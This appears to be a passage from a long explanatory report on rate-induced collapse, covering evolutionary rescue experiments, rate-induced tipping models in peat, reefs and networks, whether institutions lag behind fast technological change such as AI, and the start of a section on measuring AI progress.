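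The exact speed limit depends partly on how the researchers ran the experiment. Each day they moved one-twentieth of every culture to fresh medium, so a lineage had to multiply about twentyfold a day to keep its numbers steady. Chevin and Bridle point out that in many microbial experiments, stress slows a population's growth without shrinking it, and the population dies out because it can't make up for the dilution. If the researchers had moved half of each culture instead, some slow-growing lineages might have lasted longer.

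Jahn and colleagues found little sign that bacteria evolved resistance by different genetic routes when change was slower. Resistant bacteria averaged about two mutations each, with no significant difference between groups. Of the genes that mutated repeatedly in the comparison group, 89 percent also mutated in lineages on the fixed timetables. However, the researchers left the doubling schedule out of this analysis because so few of its lineages had reached the breakpoint. The experiment also had no group that received the full dose at once. The result suggests that intermediate mutations matter less for some drugs than for rifampicin, but it does not contradict Lindsey and colleagues' findings.

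### When slow change loses the best genotypes

In the *E. coli* experiments, the bacteria depended on new mutations. *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation* (Guzella, Dey and colleagues, 2018) tested adaptation when the useful variants already exist. The experiment used a population of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, descended from 16 wild strains. The worms could reproduce only by fertilising themselves, so they passed on their combinations of genes almost unchanged. New mutations and new gene combinations probably contributed little within 50 generations.

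The worms had adapted to a salt concentration of 25 millimolar (mM). The researchers moved four populations straight to 305 mM and kept them there for 50 generations. For seven others, they raised the concentration by 8 mM per generation until it reached 305 mM in generation 35, then held it there for another 15.

Under sudden change, a genotype called L28 took over. Under gradual change, a different genotype, L11, spread first, and L28 began to replace it only after the salt had reached its maximum.

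The reason is that the two genotypes' *fitness curves* cross. A fitness curve shows how well a genotype reproduces at each salt concentration. Guzella and colleagues measured both genotypes at three concentrations and found that L11 did better in low salt, L28 did better in high salt, and the two were about equal near 225 mM. They got similar results when the genotypes competed directly.

On the gradual schedule, the salt took 25 generations to reach 225 mM. Throughout, selection favoured L11 over L28, the genotype that would later be best. If L28 left 10 percent fewer offspring than L11 in each of those generations, the ratio of L28 to L11 would fall to 7 percent of its starting value. A genotype that becomes this rare can disappear by chance, for example because its last few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Biologists call such chance changes *genetic drift*. Sudden change avoids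 this problem because it favours L28 from the first generation.

To see whether the gradual populations had lost L28, the researchers revived frozen samples of all seven from generation 35. They divided each into one line of 10,000 worms and three lines of 2,000, and kept them at 305 mM for another 30 generations. L28 never took over in lines from three of the populations, which suggests that it had already disappeared from them. It spread in every line from a fourth population, and only in the large line from a fifth. In the other two, it spread only in some of the small lines, possibly because genotypes of nearly equal fitness kept it from spreading in the large ones.

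Freezing and reviving the worms may have caused some of these losses. Slow change could still have mattered, because a genotype is much more likely to disappear from a sample if it is already rare. Losing L28 did not stop the worms from adapting. In at least two of the three populations without it, another genotype appears to have spread in high salt.

The experiment can't show much about extinction, because the researchers kept the number of worms in each population constant. In nature, a population moved suddenly into very salty conditions might die out before its best genotype could spread. Guzella and colleagues therefore tested how well adapted a population ends up if it survives, and by that measure slow change can be worse than sudden change.

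### Can change be too slow for survival?

*Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments* (Chaturvedi and Chatterjee, 2025) describes a computer simulation in which slow change causes extinction under some conditions. The simulated population lives in two environments, such as summer and winter. The best trait value for winter stays fixed, while the best value for summer moves steadily away from it.

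When the ideal trait values for summer and winter are close, individuals do best with a value in between. When they are far apart, a compromise works badly in both seasons, and individuals do better by specialising in one. If winter conditions are common enough, the best strategy in the long run is to specialise in winter and do badly in summer. A population that does this no longer has to keep evolving.

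The danger comes before that switch. As summer changes, the best compromise moves away from the winter value, and the population follows it. Later the best value jumps back to winter's. If summer changes slowly, the population evolves in the wrong direction for many generations and may die out when the jump comes. If summer changes quickly, the jump comes before the population has evolved far, so it can recover. The simulation therefore has a *minimum* safe speed, whereas the critical rate in the moving-optimum model is a maximum.

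This happened only in a narrow range of conditions, when summer exerted stronger selection than winter and winter was just common enough to be the better season to specialise in. When summer was common enough for the population to keep adapting to it, fast change was the danger, as in the moving-optimum model.

The minimum speed also depends on a questionable simplification. The simulation calculates a single best trait value for the two seasons together and scores every individual by its distance from that value. When the value jumps, individuals near the old one leave almost no offspring. But real seasons would barely change from one generation to the next, so those individuals should do about as well as before. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee's result is worth testing, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments with living populations.

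### When slower change helps

Slower change is most useful when survival requires several new variants and each must spread before the next can help, as was the case for many survivors in the rifampicin experiment. Time matters less when a single variant is enough and is already present or arises easily. Bell describes a yeast experiment in which some populations survived a sudden move to very salty conditions because they already contained a few resistant cells. Larger populations survived more often because they were more likely to contain such cells.

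Farmers have had the same problem with powdery mildew, a fungus that attacks cereals. In the 1990s they adopted a new class of fungicides, and the fungus evolved resistance within two years through a single genetic change. In field trials, three treatments raised the share of the resistant variant from 2 to 58 percent. A fungus produces so many spores that even a rare resistant type may already be present when spraying starts.

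A population with less time to adapt can also survive if it receives enough genetic variants from elsewhere. In an experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria, researchers varied how fast an antibiotic dose rose and how many immigrants arrived from a population that had never been exposed to the drug. When few immigrants arrived, more populations survived if the dose rose slowly, but when many arrived, every population survived at either speed.

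Slow change can do harm when the variants a population will eventually need already exist but do badly in the intermediate conditions. The risk is greatest in small populations, where chance can easily eliminate a rare variant. It is probably also greater without sexual reproduction, because the worms in the salt experiment could not rebuild a lost combination of genes from copies that survived in other individuals.

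In species that reproduce sexually, gradual exposure can help a population adapt even when the gene variants it needs already exist. In one experiment, researchers exposed susceptible ryegrass plants to low doses of the weedkiller glyphosate and crossed the survivors. After three or four rounds, a third of the offspring could survive the dose farmers normally use. Crossing had combined genes that each gave only a little resistance.

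Adapting to one stress does not reliably prepare a population for another. Algae that had survived one hostile environment were more likely than algae from benign conditions to die out under a different kind of stress. Yeast populations that had survived starvation were also more likely to die out immediately under a new stress, but those that survived it were more likely to recover in later generations.

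It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger organisms. Bell expects small populations of long-lived animals and plants to depend almost entirely on existing genetic variation, because they produce too few new mutations in the time available. The stepwise route in the rifampicin experiment is therefore less likely to help them, and they may be more vulnerable to the kind of loss Guzella and colleagues found. Bell still concludes that rescue is less likely after abrupt change than after gradual change, but he calls the lack of field experiments the most serious gap in the research.

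## Can a system collapse from speed alone, with no threshold crossed?

The bacteria that Jahn and colleagues studied could evolve to survive high antibiotic doses, but not if the dose doubled every day. Something similar happens in models of systems that do not evolve, such as peat soils. Mathematicians call this *rate-induced tipping*. A system shifts to a different state because an outside condition changed too fast, though the old state would have persisted if the same change had happened slowly. In *threshold tipping*, the condition passes a value at which the old state ceases to exist, so the system shifts however slowly the condition changed.

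*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by crossing a threshold, by the speed of change, and by random shocks, and shows that all three can occur in one simple model of the Earth's energy balance.

### A ball in a moving valley

A system is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge on one side and a second valley beyond it. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the landscape represents outside conditions. The ball moves slowly because of heavy drag.

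In threshold tipping, the valley becomes shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls into the next one. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) gives the example of shallow lakes, which lose their underwater plants once the nutrient concentration passes a critical level. Adding the nutrients more slowly only delays the loss.

A few random shocks may happen to push the ball over the ridge and tip the system, even if the landscape stays still. One very large shock can do the same.

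In rate-induced tipping, the whole landscape slides sideways without changing shape. If it slides slowly, the ball keeps rolling back towards the valley floor and travels with it. If it slides fast, the ball has hardly moved by the time the ridge passes underneath, and it rolls down the far side, even though the old valley always had a floor where it could have rested. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same picture.

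If the landscape slides by less than the distance from the valley floor to the ridge, the ball stays in its valley even if the slide is instantaneous. Speed determines the outcome only for larger shifts, as in the moving-optimum model.

Wieczorek and colleagues call tipping *reversible* if the system makes a large excursion and then returns to its original stable state. Type III nerve cells behave this way. They adjust to a slowly rising voltage, even when it gets very high, but fire if the voltage rises fast enough. This sensitivity to speed helps the brain detect signals that arrive at the same moment.

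### Peat that overheats only if warming is fast

Peat consists of partly decayed plants. Microbes feed on it and give off carbon dioxide and heat. *Conditions for the Compost Bomb Instability* (Clarke, Ritchie and Cox, 2020) describes a feedback in which warmer soil makes the microbes respire faster, which warms the soil further.

The feedback does not run away if the air warms slowly. As the microbes speed up, they use up some of the stored carbon, and the smaller store limits how much heat they can produce. Eventually they consume only as much carbon as newly dead plants supply. The model soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, so no temperature is a threshold.

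If the air warms quickly, the carbon store is still nearly full when the microbes speed up. They produce heat faster than it can escape, so the soil becomes very hot and releases a burst of carbon. Luke and Cox, who proposed the model, called this the "compost-bomb instability". In *Excitability in ramped systems* (2011), Wieczorek, Ashwin, Luke and Cox derived a formula for the rate of warming above which it happens.

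Wieczorek said in Live Science's *Global Warming Could Fuel 'Compost Bombs'* that warming of about 1°C per decade would be enough if dry moss or lichen insulated the peat. That is about five times the current global average rate, but high northern latitudes, where much of the peat lies, are warming faster than average. Peat soils hold between 400 billion and a trillion tonnes of carbon, roughly as much as the atmosphere.

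*Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek, 2022) uses a similar model to explain "zombie fires", which disappear from the surface of peatland, smoulder underground through the winter and flare up again in spring. In the model, fast warming can push the peat from its normal cold state into a hot one. The critical rate of warming is a range instead of a single value, because the boundary between staying cold and overheating is blurred.

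The modellers wrote in ScienceAlert that the hot state can last up to ten years, until the peat burns out. If the temperature rises by the same amount more slowly, the peat stays cold. They added that nobody had demonstrated the transition in the field or in a laboratory, and called it "a phenomenon seen only in our models". Zombie fires do occur, but the claim that fast warming can start them is still a hypothesis.

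### A model with adaptation

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed a simpler model to cover ecosystems and societies alike. It has two equations:

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − e)²

de/dt = a(E − e).

E is the outside environment, and e is the environment to which the system is suited. Their difference, E − e, is the mismatch, a form of adaptation lag. The parameter a is the speed of adaptation, and the larger it is, the faster e catches up with E. The variable x measures the system's condition, such as the amount of living coral on a reef or the output of an economy.

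With no mismatch, the system rests at x = 1. If a shock lowers x, x recovers as long as it stays above −1 and keeps falling if it drops below −1. A mismatch of m moves the resting point down to √(1 − m²) and the point of no return up to −√(1 − m²). The two points meet at m = 1. When m is greater than 1, x falls from any starting value, and the system can recover only if the mismatch shrinks.

Now let the environment change at a steady speed r. The mismatch grows by r and shrinks by a times its own size, so

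dm/dt = r − am.

It stops growing when am = r, which gives m = r/a. The moving-optimum model has the same result, with a lag of k/s. The system can therefore survive an endless rise only if r is less than a. If it starts with no mismatch, m after time t is

m(t) = (r/a) × (1 − exp(−at)).

No value of E is dangerous in itself, since the system would recover fully at any fixed E if it had time to adapt. But the model still has a threshold, which applies to the size of the mismatch. Speed causes collapse by widening this mismatch, which the opening section calls the gap.

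A rise that stops early may be survivable even if r is greater than a. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a healthy system can survive any total change smaller than 1, even an instantaneous one, because the mismatch never reaches 1. The actual limit is higher, since x takes time to fall and e keeps catching up. Solving the equations for a system that starts at x = 1 with a = 1 gives these results:

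| Speed of change (r) | Total change when the mismatch passes 1 | Largest total change the system survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Any |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | About 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | About 3.3 |
| Instantaneous | 1 | About 2.4 |

At a speed of 1.5, the system can stay beyond the critical mismatch for a while and still recover if the change stops soon enough. Hastings and colleagues describe the same possibility for ordinary thresholds, where a system may avoid tipping if conditions pass the threshold only briefly compared with the time the system takes to respond.

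Even a speed that the system can survive makes it more fragile. At r = 0.8 and a = 1, x settles at 0.6 and the point of no return is −0.6, so a sudden loss of 1.2 causes collapse. In a constant environment, the system can survive a loss of almost 2. A system that seems to be keeping up may therefore collapse after a shock that it would once have survived.

### When systems help one another adapt

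Vasconcelos and colleagues then linked many such systems into a network. Coral reefs, for example, can receive heat-tolerant larvae from other reefs. In the network, each system's speed of adaptation depends on its neighbours:

aᵢ = a* × (1/k̄) × Σ (xⱼ + 1)/2.

Here a* is a basic speed of adaptation, k̄ is the average number of links per system, and the sum runs over the neighbours that have not tipped. A healthy neighbour (x = 1) contributes fully, one at x = 0 contributes half as much, and one that has fallen below −1 contributes nothing.

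If the average system has four links, a system with two healthy neighbours adapts at only half the basic speed. The least connected systems therefore tip first. Their collapse removes support from better-connected systems, which can then tip too. In an illustration with ten systems, a* = 1 and r = 0.7, the failures spread from the least connected to the most connected. An isolated system with a = 1 would have survived at that speed.

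This dependence lowers the critical rate even when every system has the same number of links. Following the environment strains each system and pulls its x below 1, so it supports its neighbours less, which increases the strain on them. The equations then have a stable solution only for r below about 0.65, compared with 1 for an isolated system.

In simulated networks of 1,000 systems, where a few had many links and most had few, the transition to collapse occurred at a speed of about 0.475. The least connected systems had about half the average number of links, so they could not have kept up with any speed above about 0.5. Within a narrow range of speeds, some networks survived and others collapsed, but above that range every system in every network tipped.

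The order of collapse depends on the assumption that links only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that links can also spread shocks, in which case the best-connected systems might fail sooner. For example, a bank with many trading partners has more sources of help but also more ways to lose money.

### What the paper claims about AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues list AI among several social examples. Others include workers who must acquire new skills as jobs are automated, governments that respond more slowly than opinion spreads online, and cities whose pipes decay faster than crews repair them. They write that AI develops faster "by many orders of magnitude" than governance and regulatory institutions can move or economic sectors naturally adapt. They warn that the resulting transition could do much more harm than good.

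The paper gives no measurement for this claim. Applying the model to AI would require a scale for E, estimates of r and a on that scale, and evidence that institutions fail once the mismatch passes some value, none of which the paper provides. It recommends controlling the rate of change, suggests regulation to manage the rapid spread of technology, and cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. But the model was not fitted to any data on AI, so it cannot support a particular speed limit.

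The claim about orders of magnitude is also hard to reconcile with the recommendation. If AI changed 100 times as fast as institutions adapt, halving its speed would make almost no difference in the model, because the largest survivable change would stay close to 2.4, the figure for an instantaneous jump. A modest slowdown helps much more when r is only a little above a. Separately, AI may not count as an outside condition, because governments and firms help determine how it develops.

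### How slow is slow enough?

Wieczorek and colleagues explain why a system can be unsafe even if it recovers from disturbances much faster than its surroundings change. To keep up, the system has to move as fast as its stable state, which may move much faster than the outside condition changes. If a tenth of a degree of warming shifts the stable state a long way, even slow warming can leave the system behind. This problem is hard to see in the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues because they measure the environment and the system's adaptation on the same scale.

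*Rate-induced tipping in a coral reef ecosystem* (Antidze, Hennessy and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. It models a reef where fish eat algae that would otherwise crowd out the coral. The fish feed more boldly in groups, so each one eats less as their numbers fall. The researchers raised fishing effort steadily within a range where fish, algae and coral could coexist stably at every fixed level.

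The fish and coral collapsed and algae took over at a speed of 0.004 in the model's units, but the reef kept pace at 0.000003. The calculated critical rate for these conditions was about 0.0000047. Under some other conditions, the reef survived even at 0.004.

One unit of time in the model represents 5 to 50 years, depending on how fast the coral grows. At a speed of 0.004, fishing effort would take roughly 500 to 5,000 years to cross the range studied. At the critical rate, it would take more than 400,000 years. Fishing fleets could never expand that slowly, so the model offers no usable speed limit for such a reef. The practical way to protect the reef would be to limit the total increase in fishing.

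In the model, the collapse is reversible if fishing stops at once, because a reef with only algae is not stable without fishing. On a real reef, the last fish might already have died.

A system's starting point also affects how fast a change it can survive. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (Hennessy, Popović and Sattar, 2026) models a predator and its prey in a shrinking habitat. If the habitat shrinks too fast, more predators remain than it can support, and they eat the prey down to a density too low for recovery. Both species then die out.

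The critical rate in this model is approximately

r_c = (1 − A)(2 − A)δ/2.

A is the lowest density at which the prey can sustain itself, as a share of its normal density when the two species coexist. δ is the distance between the starting conditions and an ordinary threshold. With A = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the critical rate is about 0.019. Both species survived at a speed of 0.01 and died out at 0.03. Halving δ halves the critical rate, even though the shrinking habitat moves the system away from that threshold. A low critical rate may therefore mean that the system started close to an ordinary threshold.

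Many systems have no exact critical rate, because they fluctuate. If the ball is swinging back and forth when the landscape moves, whether the ridge passes beneath it depends on where it is in its swing. Hastings and colleagues report that systems with cycles or chaotic fluctuations may have a range of speeds with different probabilities of tipping, instead of a single critical rate. The probability does not always rise steadily with speed. Random noise can also lower the critical rate, so a speed that is safe in a model without noise may be dangerous in a variable environment.

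### How much has anyone observed?

Type III nerve cells are good evidence that real systems can respond to the speed of a change, not just its size. The antibiotic experiments are closer to collapse, because they compared populations at the same dose after the dose had risen at different rates. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) also cites a demonstration by Tony and colleagues in a system with two stable states, where the outcome depended on the starting conditions as well as the speed of the change.

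Evidence from whole ecosystems is much weaker. The review by Hastings and colleagues discusses kelp forests, coral reefs and savannas in detail. All three can shift between distinct states, as when sea urchins strip a kelp forest bare. But these cases mainly concern the loss of predators or grazers, and changes in fire and climate. They do not compare the effects of the same total change at two different speeds.

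Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many forests have died back because droughts intensified faster than drought-resistant trees could spread. They acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested forests for rate-induced tipping. More generally, they say that few studies have recorded both the environmental change and its outcome, and that researchers lack general statistical methods for testing such explanations against alternatives.

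It is difficult to test whether speed alone caused a collapse because several causes usually act together. A forest may be near a threshold, face a fast change and suffer a random drought in the same decade. Hastings and colleagues note that some systems also collapse long after the change that caused the collapse. Most warning methods rely on detecting slower recovery from small disturbances, which is a sign of an approaching threshold. Some of the same signals may appear before rate-induced tipping, but they are less reliable evidence of it.

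*Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) is one of the few papers to apply rate-induced tipping to data on a human organisation. Its model assumes that a group shrinks once its membership falls below a critical size, which may change over time. Whether the modelled group dies out depends on the accumulated effect of those changes, not on the critical size at any one moment. Yoshioka used the model to reproduce the rise and fall in membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives between 1963 and 2023, and presents the result as a proof of concept. A good fit to one series cannot show that speed caused the decline. Showing that would require data on comparable cooperatives that went through the same changes more slowly.

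## Does the biology apply to human institutions?

People have long claimed that institutions lag behind technology, often without measuring the lag. Olsen (2008) writes that public-sector reformers had used this claim as a premise for three decades. He compares their reasoning to Newton's law of inertia, with institutions staying as they are until something forces them to change. He also rejects the opposite view that institutions are always changing.

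The moving-optimum model is more precise than either picture because it splits the ability to keep up into quantities that researchers can measure. It applies to institutions only to the extent that they have counterparts to those quantities that work in a similar way.

### The counterparts

| In a population | Nearest counterpart in institutions | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | The cycle on which people revise rules | Yes, for laws, constitutions and court rulings |
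| Genetic variance | The variety of rules that governments are trying | Partly, by counting policy trials |
| Strength of selection | How clearly people notice and punish failure | Only indirectly, from how long rules last |
| Plasticity | Discretion under existing rules | Only by rough proxies, such as the length of a law |
| Gene flow | Copying between jurisdictions | Yes, by recording when each government adopts a policy |

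The revision cycle is the easiest of these to measure. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) tracks laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. Legislators were most likely to make the first amendment within 20 to 30 months, and the chance then fell steeply. By the end of 2012, they had amended 591 of the 2,660 laws in the main analysis.

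Other rules have very different cycles. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) finds that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. *The Hazards of Precedent* (Keckler, 2005) examined about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court from 1819 to 2005 and counted 721, about 1.4 percent, that had "failed" as precedents. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports that major American repeals between 1877 and 2012 came in bursts, especially when a united party took power after a long time in the minority. A country therefore has no single generation time to put into the formula for a critical rate.

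China has deliberately created variety by trying policies in some places before adopting them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studied these trials from 1980 onwards and found that local politicians put in extra effort that officials could not repeat nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. An earlier version of the paper reports that more than 80 percent of the trials took place in areas more developed than the country as a whole. This is like a plant breeder testing new varieties mostly on the best soil. Counting trials shows how many options a government has tried, but misleading results can still lead it to choose badly.

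The best evidence on selection concerns how long policies last. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* compares more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or failed in American state referendums since 1900. The two groups should have been about equally popular and useful at the start. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Freitas-Groff attributes the difference mainly to fading attention and finds no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support.

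If people regularly reviewed old rules and kept the best ones, a few votes cast a century ago would matter much less. The result suggests that selection on many rules is weak. The study does not show that the surviving policies work badly, because it recorded only whether a policy was in force, not what it achieved.

Discretion works like plasticity when, for example, a judge applies an old fraud law to a new kind of deception. Americans rely heavily on this kind of adjustment because many of their most important legal texts are very hard to amend. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) finds that this is true of the Sherman Antitrust Act, among others. Direct measurements are lacking. Brenner and Fazekas reason that longer laws leave officials less discretion, and found that each extra 1,000 words in a law was associated with a 0.8 percent higher rate of being amended for the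 first time. But longer laws also cover more subjects, which gives legislators more to amend.

Constitutions complicate the comparison with biology. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that detailed constitutions last longer, and so do those that are easier to amend. A detailed text leaves less room for interpretation, but easy amendment may make up for that.

Political scientists study copying, which they call policy diffusion. They can record when one state adopts a law that another already has, but the date of adoption does not show whether the law works in the state that copied it.

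### Fast laws and slow norms

The success of a copied law may depend on habits that can't be copied. *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, by the economist Gérard Roland (2004), distinguishes institutions by how they change. Political institutions can change in large steps, sometimes almost overnight. Social norms usually change slowly and continuously, because no authority can change them by decree. Legal systems fall in between, because a parliament can rewrite a law in a day, but the law has little effect until people accept it and expect others to obey it.

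Roland compares the two kinds of change to an earthquake. Norms shift a little every year, like pressure building along a fault, until political institutions no longer fit them and change suddenly. Because the pressure in this account comes from slow change, it does not explain how rapid change could overwhelm institutions, but it does show why a single speed cannot describe how a society adapts. For example, a law requiring doctors to check diagnoses suggested by software could take effect in a day, while the habit of checking carefully might take years to spread.

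Roland uses the same distinction to explain why transplanted institutions often fail. European institutions worked well in colonies where settlers also brought European norms and knowledge, but attempts to introduce them in Africa did not produce economic growth. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of norms because the colonies also differed in wealth and in how the colonisers ruled them.

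Still, copying a law is only partly like gene flow. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, immigrants could rescue a population because a resistance gene works in any cell that carries it. A safety rule may not work without trained inspectors, independent courts and companies that expect to be caught if they break it. Even a successful law can spread slowly. American states took decades to follow Germany in adopting workers' compensation.

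How fast a government can change its rules may also be a poor predictor of how often it adapts, since a ruler who can change any rule in a day may have strong reasons not to. Roland argues that concentrated power leads to rare but abrupt change. The English Crown had to share power with feudal lords, and the political system adjusted gradually over centuries. French kings eventually gained absolute power, and only a revolution changed the system.

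### Slow managers and fast fish

Fisheries are among the few cases where researchers have records of both an environment and the institutions that respond to it. The cod fishery in the Gulf of Maine, off the north-eastern United States, is close to what the rate claim describes. Over about a decade, the gulf's surface water warmed faster than 99 percent of the global ocean. Fewer young cod joined the stock and more cod died. Pershing, Alexander and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Slow adaptation in the face of rapid warming leads to collapse* that failing to recognise the effect of the warming contributed to overfishing.

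The amount of warming mattered too. NOAA's *Warming Waters a Major Factor in Gulf of Maine Cod Collapse* (2015) explains that the gulf is near the edge of the range of cod, a coldwater species, and will support fewer of them as it warms. Better management might have prevented some of the loss but could not have stopped the warming. Without a comparable fishery that warmed by the same amount more slowly, the case cannot show how much of the damage came from the speed of the warming.

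*Path-dependent institutions drive alternative stable states in conservation* (Tekwa, Fenichel and colleagues, 2019) uses a much larger sample to examine why some fisheries overfish for decades while similar ones do not. It proposes that slow managers can become stuck in either state.

Suppose a fish stock can reach 1,000 tonnes. It grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when boats can take 125 tonnes a year indefinitely. But prices fall as more fish reach the market, so the catch with the greatest net benefit is only 80 tonnes. Two stocks can supply it:

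| | Conserved stock | Depleted stock |
|---|---|---|
| Size of stock | 800 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Share caught each year | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Annual catch | 80 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

Managers of the depleted stock might cut the share from 40 to 35 percent. The stock would recover to 300 tonnes and the yearly catch would rise to 105. The extra fish would cost more to catch than they were worth, so the managers would return to 40 percent. Managers who adjusted faster could escape depletion by holding the catch at 80 tonnes after a first cut and lowering the share as the stock grew, until the share reached 10 percent. Slow adjustment also protects the conserved stock, because managers who raise the share slightly have the same reason to lower it again.

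Tekwa and colleagues tested the model on 217 fisheries, run by 21 national and international institutions, with records between 1961 and 2009. The model explained 29 percent of the variation in average harvest rates, but predicting each fishery's rate from the average of its starting group, overfished or not, explained 27 percent. Most of the fit therefore comes from fisheries' tendency to stay as they began. Lasting differences between fisheries could also explain that tendency.

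The pattern of switches is better evidence. Where the model predicted little or no lock-in, 40 percent of fisheries switched from overfishing to conservation or the reverse, compared with only 15 percent where it predicted strong lock-in.

Two exceptions show that the managers' speed matters only relative to how fast the fish grow. Orange roughy off New Zealand grow extremely slowly, so ordinary management decisions were fast by comparison. The fishery began with a low harvest rate and switched to overfishing after marketing campaigns and mistaken estimates of the fish's growth rate. In South Africa, unusually quick action moved the Patagonian toothfish fishery towards conservation. Harvest rates fell from a high level after political pressure and the start of a large protected area in late 1996.

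This danger differs from exceeding a critical rate, because managers in the model can remain stuck even when outside conditions don't change. If an institution is stuck in this way, slowing a technology will not free it.

### Where the analogy fails

People can pass a law before a technology arrives, so an institution may start with no lag, whereas natural selection cannot prepare a population for conditions it has never met. Good forecasts therefore make institutions safer than the biological model suggests. A bad forecast can make things worse, because people may commit to rules for a technology that never appears and then have to undo them.

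The environment is also partly under human control, although Vasconcelos and colleagues' model treats it as entirely external. Governments can use taxes and rules to slow AI down if it is changing faster than their institutions can adapt. They can also speed it up, as when a government pays for faster development because it fears falling behind a rival, even while its own regulators are struggling. The fisheries model allows influence in both directions, and it produces lock-in instead of a speed limit. A realistic model of AI and institutions might therefore behave quite differently from the moving-optimum model.

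The best laying date for a great tit is the one that leaves the most surviving offspring, but institutions have no such agreed optimum. Employers and injured workers in Ogburn's America could disagree about whether the same law was out of date. An amendment is therefore not always a sign of adaptation. In one of Brenner and Fazekas's analyses, laws were about 50 percent more likely to receive a first amendment after the government had moved to the right, although the estimate is uncertain. Many of these amendments may reflect new aims rather than new conditions.

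Disagreement usually slows adaptation. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia describes how people with power in an institution can channel, delay or prevent changes to it. A bird cannot block a useful mutation in other birds to protect its own status. But people can sometimes close a gap by changing their aims. A school that cannot stop pupils from using software to write essays may assess their spoken arguments instead.

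Finally, institutional failure is less permanent than extinction, because people can build a new institution as long as their society can still function in the meantime. An institution can also fail without anyone dying, and most countries have outlived at least one constitution. But an institution's survival is a poor measure of safety. American injury law survived for decades while industrial accidents killed workers in large numbers, and a count of failed institutions would have missed those deaths.

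### What carries over

Despite these differences, faster change or slower adjustment should produce a larger lag, even when institutions adjust in bursts. Suppose a technology raises the demands on a legislature by one point a year, and the legislature catches up fully once every five years. It would be five points behind just before each revision. Doubling the speed of change would double that lag, and so would revising the rules half as often. The relationship fails when people prepare in advance or when pressure makes them adjust faster than before.

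Weak feedback is probably even more dangerous for institutions than for animals. In the moving-optimum model, poorly adapted animals leave fewer offspring, which is both the harm and the feedback, so weak feedback means less harm. But an institution can do great harm and still receive almost no pressure to improve. Cod died in the Gulf of Maine without prompting the right response, and workers suffered under laws that other people had the power to change.

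The separation can also help, because investigators can learn from a near miss in which nobody was hurt, whereas natural selection cannot act on one. Better reporting of accidents and near misses would strengthen the feedback without increasing the harm.

Intermediate steps matter for institutions as well. *Gradual institutional change* (2013) summarises the work of the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, who argue that small adjustments can add up to a transformation as important as a sudden one. For example, Roland describes how China reformed prices by freezing each firm's existing obligations under the central plan and letting it sell anything beyond them at market prices. A factory that owed the state 100 tonnes of steel at a fixed price still had to deliver them, but it could sell any extra steel for whatever buyers would pay. Markets could grow without a sudden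 collapse of the planned economy, and in principle nobody had to lose.

Roland contrasts China's growth of more than 8 percent a year with Russia's dismal first decade after communism. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the contrast does not prove that gradual reform caused China's growth. The steel example does show that an intermediate step is useful when it works well enough for people to keep it while they prepare the next one. The first mutations in the rifampicin experiment were also useful before later ones arrived, because they protected bacteria at low doses.

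Small steps fail when the halfway point is worse than the start. In the fisheries model, a slight cut in fishing lowers the net benefit, so managers reverse it. Tekwa and colleagues therefore recommend fast but controlled campaigns to move a depleted fishery to conservation. Slower change helps only if it gives people time to take steps that can last.

### No known speed limit for society

Nobody can yet calculate a critical rate for human institutions. The measurements are missing, and a society has no single speed of adjustment because its laws, norms and courts adjust at different speeds. The largest gap that institutions can survive may not be fixed either, because people can repair or replace a failing institution.

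Plasticity makes the critical rate uncertain even for great tits, whose optimum is clear. Estimates for institutions would have to allow for discretion that nobody has measured directly, and for people who change their plans when they learn about the estimate.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes assessing the risk from AI with indicators derived from theoretical ecology. It illustrates the method with three indicators derived from models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limitations of the analysis and what it could mean for AI governance. Before governments could rely on such an indicator as a warning, researchers would need suitable data on institutions, and evidence that the indicator had risen before past failures and stayed low when institutions coped.

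Institutions can be compared without a critical rate. If two regulators face the same new product, and one usually responds within two years while the other takes ten, the second is likely to leave people exposed for longer. That conclusion requires only their response times and some agreement about what counts as an adequate response.

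## How fast is AI changing, and in what units?

A regulator's response time can be measured in months or years, but the speed of AI progress has no natural unit. Researchers measure it in index points, hours of human work or dollars, and the same progress can look steady in one unit and explosive in another. Anyone who claims that AI changes faster than institutions adapt has to choose a unit, and that choice affects how far behind the institutions seem.

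### The main measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many tests, known as *benchmarks*, into one number. It assumes that a score depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

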